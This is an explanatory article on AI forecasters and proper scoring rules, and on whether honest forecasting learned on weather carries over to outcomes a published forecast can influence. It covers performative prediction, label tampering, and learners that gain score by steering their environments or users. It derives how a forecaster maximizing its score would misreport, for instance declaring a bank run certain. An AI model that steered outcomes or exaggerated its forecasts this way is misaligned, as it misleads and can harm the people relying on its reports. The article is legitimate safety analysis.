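# Training Forecasters on Outcomes They Cannot Affect, and Whether Their Honesty Carries Over to Outcomes They Can

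## Calibration, scoring rules and forecasts that change what they predict

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to a possible future event, such as a 70 percent chance of rain tomorrow or a 10 percent chance that depositors will rush to withdraw their money from a bank this month. Meteorologists, economists and financial analysts routinely issue such forecasts. Some artificial intelligence researchers would like to build systems that do little else. They call such a system an oracle, an AI that only answers questions.

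A forecast can't change whether it rains, but it can change whether a bank run happens. If a trusted forecaster puts the chance of a run at 90 percent, some depositors withdraw their money, which makes a run more likely. A forecaster trained or paid by results can therefore score well on rain only by judging the weather well, but might also score well on bank runs by influencing depositors. Suppose developers train a forecaster only on events like rain, until its probabilities are accurate and it reports them honestly. Whether it will do the same for bank runs depends a good deal on what "accurate" and "honestly" mean, and both words are hard to define.

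### Calibration and accuracy

A forecaster is calibrated if, among the events to which it assigns probability p, a fraction p happen. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) gives the example of a forecaster for whom 30 percent of the events rated at 30 percent occur. Dawid also noted that calibration is a weak requirement, because a forecaster who quotes the long-run frequency of rain every day is calibrated too.

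*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) illustrates the point with a toy climate in which it rains every other day. In the table below, the forecaster in the top row knows the pattern, the one in the middle row knows only that half of all days are wet, and the one in the bottom row knows the pattern but gives less extreme probabilities than it justifies.

| Forecast on wet days | Forecast on dry days | Calibration error | Refinement error | Brier score |
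|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0, so lower is better. It is the sum of calibration error and refinement error. Calibration error is the average squared difference between each day's forecast and the frequency of rain on all days given that forecast. Refinement error is the variance of outcomes among days given the same forecast, averaged over all days.

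On calibration alone, the forecaster who always reports 50 percent does as well as the one who is right every day, and better than the timid one, who reports 75 percent on days when the event happens and 25 percent on days when it doesn't. But the timid forecaster's squared error is a quarter of the constant forecaster's. A reader who notices the timidity can also correct it by reading 75 as 100 and 25 as 0, but can't do the same for the constant forecasts because they are identical every day.

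A forecaster can also be calibrated without knowing the subject. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a suitable randomised procedure guarantees calibration in the long run, whatever the weather does, without using any knowledge of meteorology. Foster and Hart conclude that experts should be tested by the Brier score, and *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) repeats the warning that calibration alone cannot distinguish expertise from an uninformative procedure. A forecaster that stays calibrated on an unfamiliar subject may therefore just be predicting base rates.

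### Scores that favour a true report

The squared-error score came out of a long quarrel over how to grade weather forecasts. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, described grading systems that tempted forecasters to hedge, since it is often easier to work out what a forecast will do to one's score than to work out the weather. Brier, who worked at the United States Weather Bureau, wanted a scheme that would "influence the forecaster in no undesirable way". The paper tries the squared-error formula on ten real forecasts, with rain on three of the ten occasions. Reporting 0.3 every time would have scored 0.42, against 0.19 for the real forecasts. (Brier added the errors for rain and for no rain together, so both figures are double what they would be on the scale above.)

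A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster maximises its expected score by reporting the probability it believes, provided the report cannot change the outcome. The rule is strictly proper if every other report gives a lower expected score. In their review, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) credit the first clear statement of the idea to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy.

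Two strictly proper rules recur in the literature. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who reports probability p receives log p if the event happens and log(1 − p) if it does not. Under the quadratic rule, which is Brier's score written as a reward, the forecaster receives −(1 − p)² if the event happens and −p² if it does not. Many statisticians write both rules as penalties, which only flips the signs. As Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, the logarithmic rule is the negative of the cross-entropy loss that developers minimise when they train large language models.

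If a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 0.7 and reports p, its expected quadratic score is −[0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p²], which equals −0.21 − (p − 0.7)². The first term does not depend on p, and the second is zero only at p = 0.7, so the expected score is highest there. The expected logarithmic score, 0.7 log p + 0.3 log(1 − p), has slope 0.7/p − 0.3/(1 − p), which is also zero at p = 0.7. For contrast, the table includes a linear rule, under which the forecaster's score is the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred.

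| Report | Expected quadratic score | Expected logarithmic score | Expected linear score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.693 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | −0.21 | −0.611 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | −0.25 | −0.765 | 0.66 |
| 1.0 | −0.30 | −∞ | 0.70 |

Under the linear rule, a forecaster gets the best expected score by claiming certainty, so the rule is not proper. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) shows that, technical exceptions aside, every proper rule comes from a convex curve G, where G(q) is the expected score of a forecaster who believes q and reports q. If the forecaster believes q but reports p, the expected score is the height at q of the tangent to G at p. A convex curve never dips below its tangents, so a false report can never have a higher expected score than a true one.

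For the quadratic rule, the curve is G(q) = −q(1 − q). At q = 0.7 the curve is at −0.21, and the tangent at 0.9 lies below it at −0.25, as in the table. The curve also rises towards both ends, so a truthful forecaster expects a score of −0.21 on a 70 percent event and −0.09 on a 90 percent event. A rain forecaster cannot exploit this difference because the forecast does not affect whether it rains.

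### When the report moves the outcome

The derivation assumes the 0.7 stays fixed whatever the forecaster reports. To drop that assumption, let the response function f(p) be the probability that the event happens once the forecaster has reported p. An outcome is exogenous if its probability does not depend on the forecast, in which case f is constant. It is influenceable if its probability depends on the forecast or on anything else the forecaster does.

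Oesterheld and colleagues work through a bank run of this kind. A newspaper's AI publishes a probability p, readers decide whether to withdraw their money, and the chance of a run becomes

f(p) = p − (3/2)(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

A report of 0.3 is too high, because it produces a run with probability 0.246, and a report of 0.7 is slightly low, because it produces one with probability 0.718. At 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 the subtracted term is zero, so the forecast is exactly right. Each of these is a fixed point, which is a forecast p that is correct after it has been made, so that f(p) = p.

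Economists worried about such feedback long before computer scientists did. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the worry to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, replied that a correct public forecast exists whenever the response function f is continuous. On a plot of f(p) against p, the curve starts on or above the diagonal f(p) = p at p = 0 and ends on or below it at p = 1. A continuous curve must therefore meet the diagonal at some p, and that p is a correct forecast. The argument doesn't give a forecaster a reason to choose a correct forecast, or to choose well if there are several.

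*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought the subject into machine learning with a general framework. It calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In the paper's opening example, a lender rates an applicant as risky and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper also introduces the performative optimum, the forecast with the highest expected score when its effect on the outcome is taken into account.

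The performative optimum and the fixed point can differ, as Perdomo and colleagues illustrate with a biased coin. With one choice of numbers, the coin lands heads with probability f(p) = 0.7 + 0.1(p − 0.5), so a forecast above one half makes heads slightly more likely. The fixed point is about 0.722. The performative optimum under the quadratic score is 0.75, although after a report of 0.75 the coin lands heads only 72.5 percent of the time. Both figures would be 0.7 if the forecast had no influence, but once it does, a strictly proper score no longer guarantees that an honest forecast scores best.

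### What an honest forecast would be

An honest forecast of rain is the probability that the forecaster believes. This definition is incomplete for a bank run, because the forecaster's belief depends on what it is about to report. At least three standards could complete the definition, and they can lead to different forecasts for the same question.

One possible standard of honesty, the fixed-point standard, requires a forecast to be correct after the forecaster has made it. Oesterheld and colleagues adopt it because a reader could draw no useful conclusion from a report if the resulting probability could be far from it. But three different reports meet the standard in their bank example, and the choice among them matters to depositors, since the bank probably survives if the forecaster reports 0.1 and probably fails if it reports 0.9. The standard leaves that choice to the forecaster, and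 Oesterheld and colleagues say that one would want it to pick good fixed points over bad ones.

Alternatively, the forecast might have to be correct for a world in which nobody saw it. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed this standard in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* because an oracle that can only answer questions can still manipulate people through its answers. Their "counterfactual oracle" is scored only on the rare occasions when its answer stays hidden until the outcome is known.

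They tested the idea on made-up companies whose profits respond to the forecast. Each company earns 70 percent of what it would have earned without a forecast, plus 60 percent of whatever the oracle predicts. If a company would have earned 6 and the oracle reports 6, the actual profit is 7.8. The oracle has correctly reported what the company would have earned without a forecast, but a reader who took the 6 for a forecast of actual profit would be off by 1.8. The fixed point, where the forecast matches the actual profit, is 10.5, so the two standards call for very different forecasts.

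Finally, the forecaster might report the probability of an event under a stated action, such as a 5 percent chance of a run if the central bank guarantees deposits and a 40 percent chance if it does nothing. Such a forecast is correct if the event has the stated probability once someone takes that action. This helps a decision-maker compare options, and it makes the decision's effect part of the question. But depositors may read the forecast too, so the chance of a run under a guarantee could still vary with the number reported, and one would then have to ask which of the other two standards applies under each action. Scoring is also difficult because only the forecast for the chosen action can be compared with an outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues cite a 2010 result by Othman and Sandholm that an expert whose forecasts guide a decision may have an incentive to misreport even under a proper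 scoring rule.

### Two questions about transfer

These standards are all about how a forecast relates to the world. They do not cover how the forecaster chose the forecast, which is where much of the safety concern lies. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) include this in their definition of honesty in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They define an honest predictor as "calibrated, fair, and non-strategic", meaning that its prior assumptions, design and data determine what it reports, and preferences about the effects of the answer play no part. A predictor can meet this definition and still be mistaken.

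Hardt and Mendler-Dünner offer a way to quantify the strategic part. They split a predictor's error after deployment into its error on the world as it currently stands, which learning reduces, and the change in error from shifting the world, which they call steering. In the coin example, if the current report is 0.7, heads has probability 0.72 and the expected squared error is 0.2020. Moving the report to 0.75 would raise the error to 0.2025 if the coin stayed as it was. But the new report also raises the probability of heads to 0.725, which brings the error down to 0.2000, so the whole gain comes from steering.

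Whether good behaviour transfers from rain to bank runs is therefore two questions. The first is whether the forecaster stays calibrated, so that 70 percent of the events to which it assigns 0.7 happen even when its reports affect them. The second is whether it still avoids steering, which means choosing its reports without regard to what they will bring about. Training on rain gives no direct evidence on the second question. Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein observe in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that if an oracle's predictions affected none of the outcomes in its training data, the data do not determine how it will behave when its predictions do have effects.

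A forecaster can be accurate while steering outcomes, and it can be inaccurate even with no incentive to steer. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes predictors that actively shape outcomes and still make predictions that no efficient test can distinguish from what really happens. Similarly, suppose a forecaster chose 0.9 over 0.6 for every bank like the one in the example, because near-certain events score better. Runs would then occur at nine in ten of those banks, and the forecaster would be perfectly calibrated. Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracle, by contrast, has no incentive to steer anyone, but its published profit figure is off by 1.8.

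## When a training outcome is really out of the forecaster's reach

Weather is a reasonable starting point for a developer who wants to train a forecaster only on outcomes it cannot affect, but every training procedure compares the forecast with a label rather than with the weather itself. The label is the recorded answer to a question, such as the day's highest reading on a particular thermometer. People or software choose the questions, decide which records to keep, and pick one of several trained models for use. If a forecast can influence the label or any of these choices, the forecaster may gain by giving a forecast it doesn't believe, even when it cannot affect the event.

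### The condition in causal terms

Let p_i be the forecast on question i, y_i its label (1 if the record shows that the event happened, 0 if not) and S a proper score. Over a training run, the forecaster's total score is

Σ S(p_i, y_i),

where the sum covers every question that someone asked and whose record someone kept. The proof that honesty pays assumes that a change in p_i alters a single term of this sum, and alters it only through p_i. So there must be no causal path from the report to the label, to the choice of questions, or to the decision about which records to keep.

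The fourth path is the choice between trained models. That choice should favor models that forecast well, so a forecast should affect it, but only through the score on its own question. If the forecast also makes later questions easier, the model must get no credit for that.

### The label

Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 20 percent chance that the temperature will reach 22°C today. An honest report has an expected quadratic score of −0.16. A forecaster that can make the thermometer read 22°C can report 100 percent and score 0, the best possible score, whatever the air temperature is.

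French police are investigating what may be a real case of this, the suspected tampering with a weather sensor. Polymarket, a prediction market, settled its bets on the daily high in Paris by a single sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport, owned by the national weather service, Météo-France. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, by Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, reports that on 6 April 2026, after an afternoon of about 18°C, the reading jumped to 22°C at around seven in the evening. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that on 15 April the temperature had peaked at 18.8°C and begun to fall when the reading rose from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes and the humidity fell sharply. On both days, the spike became the official high.

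According to Kennedy and colleagues, one user won $14,000 on the first spike and one won about $20,000 on the second. NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports the second win as $21,398 on a stake of $119. A return of 180 times the stake implies a market probability of less than 1 percent. The bet was 20 times the trader's usual size, no other weather station in the area recorded the spike, and the trader later deleted the account. Press accounts disagree on some details. Mealha's *Hair dryer trick behind €25,000 win?* gives almost €30,000 for the first win and 19 April for the second spike. Bets on the two days' contracts totaled about $1.4 million, and each contract drew more than double the usual volume.

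Météo-France inspected the station and filed a complaint with the airport police for tampering with an automated data processing system. Forum users suggested that someone had used a hair dryer or a lighter, but the press reports don't confirm a cause or name a suspect. Polymarket switched to a sensor at Le Bourget airport on 19 April, but Mealha reports that the company didn't cancel the contracts or refund the bets.

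The Paris prosecutor's cybercrime unit opened an investigation on 4 May. On 16 July the French gambling regulator, the ANJ, ordered internet providers to block Polymarket for promoting illegal gambling. ANJ's *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026) gives the weather bets as an example of bets that appeared rigged. By late August Polymarket was contesting the ban, according to Boursorama's *Paris sur la météo, les guerres, la politique* (2026).

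If the allegation is true, someone made a very poor weather forecast match the label by tampering with the measurement. ANJ's *Prediction market platforms* warns that people who can bet on an event and also influence its probability have a financial incentive to bring it about, as with sabotage in sport. Here the bets depended on one exposed instrument, which a person could tamper with even though nobody could change the temperature of Paris. After the move to Le Bourget, they still depend on one site. A rule that compared several stations would have caught both spikes, and outsiders did catch them by looking at the data. One was Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist whose firm certifies insurance policies that pay out on weather readings and therefore monitors the airport station.

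A model that only produces text can't physically tamper with a weather sensor, but its forecasts may influence the people who label the outcomes. Someone who has just read a 90 percent forecast of rain may be more likely to count a few drops as rain. Developers can prevent this by setting the labeling rule in advance and having someone record the label before seeing the forecast.

It also matters who records the outcomes. *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co* (Gil, 2026) reports that Kalshi, another prediction market, agreed in August 2026 to settle some of its weather bets on data from The Weather Company. That company also publishes forecasts, through The Weather Channel app and weather.com, so it now supplies some of the labels people could use to grade its own forecasts, though there is no sign of misuse.

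### The questions and the records

A forecaster can also improve its average score by getting easier questions. Imagine a weather app whose developers score its forecasts wherever its users happen to be. Half the users live in a desert where the chance of rain is 5 percent every day, and half live in hills where it is 50 percent. Honest forecasts have an expected quadratic score of −0.0475 in the desert and −0.25 in the hills, which averages about −0.149. If the hill users stop using the app, the average improves to −0.0475 even though no forecast has improved. An app could drive those users away by publishing useless forecasts for the hills, which would lower its score until they left.

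Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, describe how a system that recommends news or other content can raise its measured accuracy by driving away the people it predicts badly. A weather forecaster can't influence which cases it is scored on in this way if the places and dates are chosen in advance. Asking the same question twice also needs care, because whoever asks the second time may have seen the first forecast.

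The remaining data path is through records that someone discards. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, compared almost 13 million rain forecasts from the US National Weather Service and two commercial providers. The Weather Service's website did not display forecasts of 0 percent and seldom displayed 10 percent. If they had dropped the blank days, whether a day counted would have depended on the forecast. They treated a blank as a forecast of 0 percent instead.

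The treatment of blanks changes the forecaster's incentives. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 30 percent. An honest report has an expected penalty of 0.21. If blanks are dropped from the data, a report of 0 percent removes the day and incurs no penalty. If blanks count as 0 percent, the same report has an expected penalty of 0.30, so the honest report is better.

Most missing data don't cause this harm. In the study, between 5 and 7 percent of the possible forecast-observation pairs were missing, mostly because a station was down for maintenance or its readings failed a quality check, neither of which depends on the forecast.

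### The choice between models

Krueger and colleagues studied when a learning system will improve its score by using its own outputs to change the data it receives later. They built two very simple tests in which this was possible but unwanted.

In one test, the learner predicts two random numbers in every round, and its loss is the squared error. Both numbers average zero, so the best prediction for the round is zero for each. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round instead of having variance σ². The high prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected error in the current round and removes σ² from the expected error in the next. The learner passes if it still predicts zero.

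The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. A learner that always cooperates therefore averages 0, while one that always defects averages −1/2. The researchers set the learner to count only the current reward, so it should defect. Cooperation is a failure here because the learner accepts a lower reward now to improve its reward in the next round.

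Learners given standard training passed both tests almost every time. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, learners often failed both tests. They were scored the same way as before, but the selection step compared them after their earlier moves had taken effect, so it favoured those that had made their own surroundings easier.

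Looking further ahead was only part of the cause, since failures occurred even when selection followed every round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also responds to a correlation. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too, so it tends to be receiving the reward for that earlier cooperation. They found the same effect in Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action from experience, with no selection between learners. In 10 of 30 runs, the learner ended up cooperating most of the time. The researchers had chosen starting conditions that made this possible, and without them the learner always defected.

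Their remedy, context swapping, moves learners between copies of the environment. If a learner makes its environment easier, the next learner placed there gets the benefit, so the first gains no advantage in selection. In the two tests, this reduced failures to nearly the level of standard training, although with populations of ten and selection after every round, learners still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time. Context swapping also prevented the Q-learning failures.

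Context swapping, the remedy, did not work in a more elaborate simulation of a news service. A recommender learned to predict which type of article each user would click. Seeing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests drift further and the mix of users change faster. Among recommenders with more than 60 percent accuracy, those trained this way changed their users more than equally accurate ones trained without it. Context swapping made no significant difference to the drift, probably because the copies of the service grew apart and good predictions in one were no longer good in another. The influence on users was built into the simulation, so these results concern how selection affects the use of that influence and can't be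 used to estimate how much influence real recommenders have.

A forecaster trained on a fixed archive of past rainfall cannot make its next question easier, and Krueger and colleagues agree that fixed data give it no incentive to do so. Selection on the archive alone would just favour accurate forecasters. But suppose developers train ten models on rainfall, find them equally good, and keep whichever does best on live forecasts of bank runs. For banks like the one in the earlier example, where 0.9 scores better than the equally correct 0.6, the developers would tend to keep a model that reports 0.9, even though it was trained only on rainfall. This is why some proposed training rules forbid any feedback from the outcomes of published forecasts.

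### Rewards other than accuracy

Even when all four paths are closed, a forecaster may still misreport if something besides the accuracy score rewards misreporting. Rain forecasts are a well-documented example of distorted reports about an event the forecaster cannot affect.

Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, checked 14 months of forecasts for 42 places in the United States. When The Weather Channel gave a 20 percent chance of rain for the same day, it rained 5.5 percent of the time. Same-day forecasts averaged 23.2 percent, but it rained 18.0 percent of the time. Near-term forecasts between 40 and 90 percent were well calibrated, so The Weather Channel exaggerated the chance of rain mostly on days when rain was unlikely.

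The popular explanation is that viewers blame the forecaster when they get soaked after a forecast of 5 percent, but hardly notice when they carry an umbrella they don't need. A small calculation shows how complaints could produce the pattern. Suppose that the forecaster loses K points to complaints when it rains after a forecast below 20 percent, on a scale where the worst possible forecast loses 1 point. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 5.5 percent but reports 20 percent loses (0.20 − 0.055)², or about 0.021, in expected score, and avoids an expected loss of 0.055K from complaints. The forecaster therefore comes out ahead by exaggerating if K is more than about 0.38. A forecaster who believes the chance is 40 percent has no reason to exaggerate, because that forecast is already above 20 percent.

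There is better evidence that The Weather Channel exaggerated low chances of rain than that it did so deliberately. The Daily Omnivore's *wet bias* (2014) describes the exaggeration as deliberate and reports that the channel has admitted to it. Bickel and Kim, who worked closely with one of the channel's meteorologists, suggest that the software may have caused it. Forecasters there changed the description, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and a program then adjusted the probability. Their changes seemed to add considerable skill overall, but they also introduced the bias at low probabilities.

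The bias may have shrunk since the first study, in which day-ahead forecasts exceeded the frequency of rain by 3.4 percentage points on average. In Bickel and colleagues' data from 2008 to 2010, the gap was 3.2 points in the cooler half of the year and 0.6 points in the warmer half. The Weather Service, which has no advertisers, gave forecasts that were too low on average, by 1.7 points in the cooler half and 3.0 in the warmer half, though part of that could come from counting its blank forecasts as 0 percent. These averages cover all forecasts, so they could hide a bias at low probabilities.

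Developers of AI forecasters face the same hazard if they train a model on both accuracy and users' approval. Even when the model cannot affect the event, its report affects whether users approve. Krueger and colleagues point out that whenever training uses human feedback, a system can also improve its results by changing what people prefer.

### Past weather and past elections

An outcome can be out of a forecaster's reach because it has already happened. A model trained in 2026 to forecast a 2019 election, using only information from before the vote, cannot change who won. The same is true of past bank runs and market crashes. Developers who want labels that their model cannot influence therefore don't need to train it only on weather.

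| Training data | Can the model's reports change the labels? | Could earlier forecasts have shaped the labels? | Can published forecasts change future outcomes of this kind? | Do the data include people reacting to forecasts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past weather | No | No | No | No |
| Past elections and bank runs | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Current elections and bank runs, with published forecasts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

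The table assumes reliable instruments, and "weather" here means physical conditions such as rainfall and wind speed. It doesn't include the number of people killed by a hurricane, because a forecast can change that number by leading people to evacuate.

Weather has the advantage that its past labels do not depend on what earlier forecasters said, whereas historical labels about people often do, and a model can learn the wrong lesson from them. Krueger and colleagues recount a 2015 example from Rich Caruana and colleagues, in which patients with asthma appeared to be at lower risk from pneumonia because doctors had judged them to be in danger and treated them more aggressively. A hospital that relied on the prediction and gave them less care would have removed the treatment that kept them safe. Similarly, if regulators privately warned of trouble at certain banks and the government then guaranteed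 their deposits, a model trained on bank records might learn that banks with that sort of trouble rarely suffer runs.

The other advantage is that, after deployment, developers can publish a rain forecast today, then score it and train on the result tomorrow, without the forecast having affected the rain. This also tests the model on an outcome that can't be in its training text, whereas the result of an old election might be. If developers do the same with upcoming elections, the published forecasts can influence the results on which they later train the model.

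Regular retraining on human affairs could again reward self-fulfilling forecasts, even if each new version sees only resolved questions. Suppose last year's version predicted a bank run and helped cause it by doing so. This year's version, trained on that outcome, scores well by making the same forecast. It cannot have caused the run, but training still rewards it for resembling a model that did. This resemblance is much like the correlation in the Q-learning experiments, where a learner's current move stood in for its previous one.

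Weather data, however, contain no examples of people reading a forecast and changing the outcome as a result, so a forecaster can't learn from rainfall records how depositors respond to a published chance of a bank run. Archives of elections and financial panics do contain evidence about how people respond, which a forecaster needs if its published forecasts are to be accurate. The same evidence would help it steer people, and whether it would do so depends on how it generalises from its training. Leaving such archives out of the scored questions may not keep that knowledge from a language model, because its earlier training text probably included a good deal about bank runs.

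## What accuracy scores reward once the forecast moves the outcome

Oesterheld and colleagues worked out which report earns the highest expected score when a forecaster can raise its score both by judging the outcome better and by making the outcome easier to predict. They assume that the forecaster knows the response function f and considers how its report will affect the outcome when choosing what to report, which makes it a consequence-aware predictor. Training on rain might or might not produce such a forecaster, but their result shows what a proper score would reward it for doing.

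### The condition for the best report

In terms of the convex curve G behind a proper score, a forecaster who believes q but reports p expects to score G(p) + G′(p)(q − p), the height of the tangent. For a bank run, q becomes f(p), so the expected score is

G(p) + G′(p)(f(p) − p).

At a best report between 0 and 1, the slope of this expression must be zero. Differentiating it gives

G″(p)(f(p) − p) + G′(p)f′(p) = 0.

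The term G″(p)(f(p) − p) concerns accuracy. G″ is positive because G is convex, so the term favors a higher report when p is below the resulting probability f(p) and a lower one when p is above it.

The term G′(p)f′(p) rewards the forecaster for making the outcome more predictable. G′(p) is how much more the forecaster scores if the event happens than if it doesn't. Under the quadratic rule, a forecaster who reports 0.7 scores −0.09 if the event happens and −0.49 if it doesn't, so G′(0.7) is 0.4. f′(p) is how fast the event's probability rises as the report rises. If the report has no influence, f′(p) is zero, only the accuracy term remains, and the best report is the event's true probability.

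Take an election in which voters like to back a winner. A candidate wins with probability 0.7 if the forecaster reports 0.7, and each extra 10 points in the forecast adds 2 points to the candidate's chances, so f(p) = 0.7 + 0.2(p − 0.7). The only fixed point is 0.7. For the quadratic rule, G′(p) = 2p − 1 and G″(p) = 2, and the condition becomes

2(0.56 − 0.8p) + 0.2(2p − 1) = 0,

which gives p ≈ 0.767. After that report, the candidate wins with probability 0.713. The table splits the expected penalty into the part due to misreporting, (p − f(p))², and the part due to the uncertainty of the result, f(p)(1 − f(p)).

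| Report | Chance of winning afterwards | Penalty for misreporting | Penalty for uncertainty | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.700 | 0.700 | 0 | 0.2100 | −0.2100 |
| 0.767 | 0.713 | 0.0028 | 0.2045 | −0.2073 |
| 0.850 | 0.730 | 0.0144 | 0.1971 | −0.2115 |
| 1.000 | 0.760 | 0.0576 | 0.1824 | −0.2400 |

A small exaggeration lowers the total penalty. Raising the report from 0.70 to 0.71 adds about 0.00006 to the penalty for misreporting but cuts the penalty for uncertainty by about 0.0008. The misreporting penalty grows with the square of the error, so further exaggeration eventually raises the total, but only once the forecast is more than 5 percentage points too high.

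If the fixed point were 0.3, the forecaster would do best by reporting 0.233, and if it were 0.5, by reporting 0.5. The distortion grows with the forecaster's influence. With a fixed point of 0.7 and a slope of 0.375, the forecaster does best by reporting that the candidate is certain to win, although the candidate then wins only 81 percent of the time. The logarithmic rule penalizes overconfidence more heavily. In the original example, with a slope of 0.2, the best report under that rule is about 0.752, and the candidate then wins with probability 0.710.

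### The bank run again

The response function in the bank example, f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9), has three fixed points, but the report with the best expected quadratic score is not one of them.

| Report | Probability of a run afterwards | Expected quadratic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.082 | −0.078 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.090 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.240 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.090 |
| 1 | 0.946 | −0.054 |

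The best report is 1. The expected score is still rising there, so the forecaster would go higher if it could. The best low report is about 0.03, which would probably save the bank, but it scores worse than reporting that a run is certain.

The score does not measure what happens to the bank or its depositors. It favors announcing that a run is certain because, given how these depositors respond, that announcement is wrong only 5.4 percent of the time, while the announcement that a run is impossible is wrong 8.1 percent of the time. If depositors responded slightly differently, the same score would favor the announcement that usually saves the bank.

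Under the logarithmic rule, a report of 1 incurs an infinite penalty if no run happens, so the best report is lower, at about 0.973. The probability of a run is then 0.937. The forecast is less extreme than under the quadratic rule, but the bank still probably fails.

### How common and how large the errors are

These examples are typical. At a fixed point the accuracy term is zero, so a fixed point between 0 and 1 can be the best report only if the other term is also zero. That happens only if f′(p) = 0, meaning that small changes in the report have no effect, or if G′(p) = 0, which under the quadratic and logarithmic rules is true only at 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general result for any twice differentiable, strictly proper rule. If the response function is drawn at random from a smooth and sufficiently spread-out distribution, then with probability 1 no report strictly between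 0 and 1 is both a fixed point and the best report.

The problem also remains when the forecast has only weak influence. For any strictly proper scoring rule and any fixed point p* between 0 and 1, Oesterheld and colleagues construct a response function f under which p* is the only fixed point and some other report scores higher. They start with f(p) = p, where every forecast comes true and some other report, usually a more extreme one, scores higher than p*. They then move f very slightly towards p*, which makes p* the only fixed point but barely changes the scores, so the other report still scores higher.

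The slope of f limits the error, however. If it is never steeper than L, rearranging the condition shows that the best report differs from the resulting probability by at most L|G′(p)|/G″(p), which is at most L/2 for the quadratic rule and about 0.22L for the logarithmic rule. With a slope of 0.2, the forecast can be off by up to 10 percentage points under the quadratic rule and about 4.5 under the logarithmic rule. In simulations with two outcomes and linear response functions, Oesterheld and colleagues found that the worst cases reached these limits for slopes up to 0.5.

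A small error of this kind doesn't mean that the report is near a fixed point. The upper bound on its distance from the fixed point is the error limit divided by 1 − L, which is useless when L is close to 1. In one of their constructions, any report p up to 0.8 leads to a probability of 0.024 + 0.97p, and any higher report leads to 0.8. The only fixed point is 0.8, where the expected quadratic score is −0.16. Reporting 0 instead lowers the event's probability from 0.8 to 0.024, so the report is off by only 2.4 percentage points and the expected score rises to −0.024.

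Oesterheld and colleagues measured the errors in less contrived cases by generating 1,000 random linear response functions for questions with five possible outcomes. They dropped 52 that took more than two minutes to solve and computed the best report under the quadratic rule for the other 948. The average distance between the report and the resulting probabilities was 0.100, equivalent to moving about 7 percentage points from one outcome to another. The median was 0.076, and a quarter of the errors exceeded 0.138. The average distance between the report and the fixed point was 0.152.

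Stronger influence went with larger errors, but the correlation was only 0.31, so knowing how strongly the public responds to a forecast isn't enough to predict very precisely how misleading it will be. Errors correlated more strongly, at 0.41, with how far the fixed point was from giving all five outcomes equal probability.

The forecasters in these simulations had a lot of power over outcomes. The reported figures imply that, in the direction of greatest influence, outcomes moved by about 0.56 on average for each unit of change in the report. Few real forecasts are likely to have that much effect, and real responses need not be linear. The simulations show that large errors don't require carefully chosen examples, but they can't be used to estimate how far a real AI forecaster would mislead people.

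### Rules designed to keep the error small

The limit on the error depends on G′/G″, and when there are two outcomes, a designer can choose a curve that keeps this ratio small everywhere. If G′(p) = e^(Kp), then G′/G″ is 1/K at every p, and the error is at most L/K. In the election example, setting K = 20 lowers the best report from 0.767 to 0.7125, and the candidate then wins with probability 0.7025.

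However, such a rule makes accuracy matter far more at some probabilities than at others. With K = 20, misreporting by a given amount lowers the expected score 28 times as much when the true probability is 2/3 as when it is 1/2. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.001 instead of 0.01 requires K = 200, which raises the ratio to about 300 trillion. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a model trained this way might predict much worse near 1/2 than near 2/3, and that nobody would pay a human forecaster millions of dollars in one case and a few cents in the other. They also prove that for any rule that guarantees a small error, the ratio between the highest and lowest stakes grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

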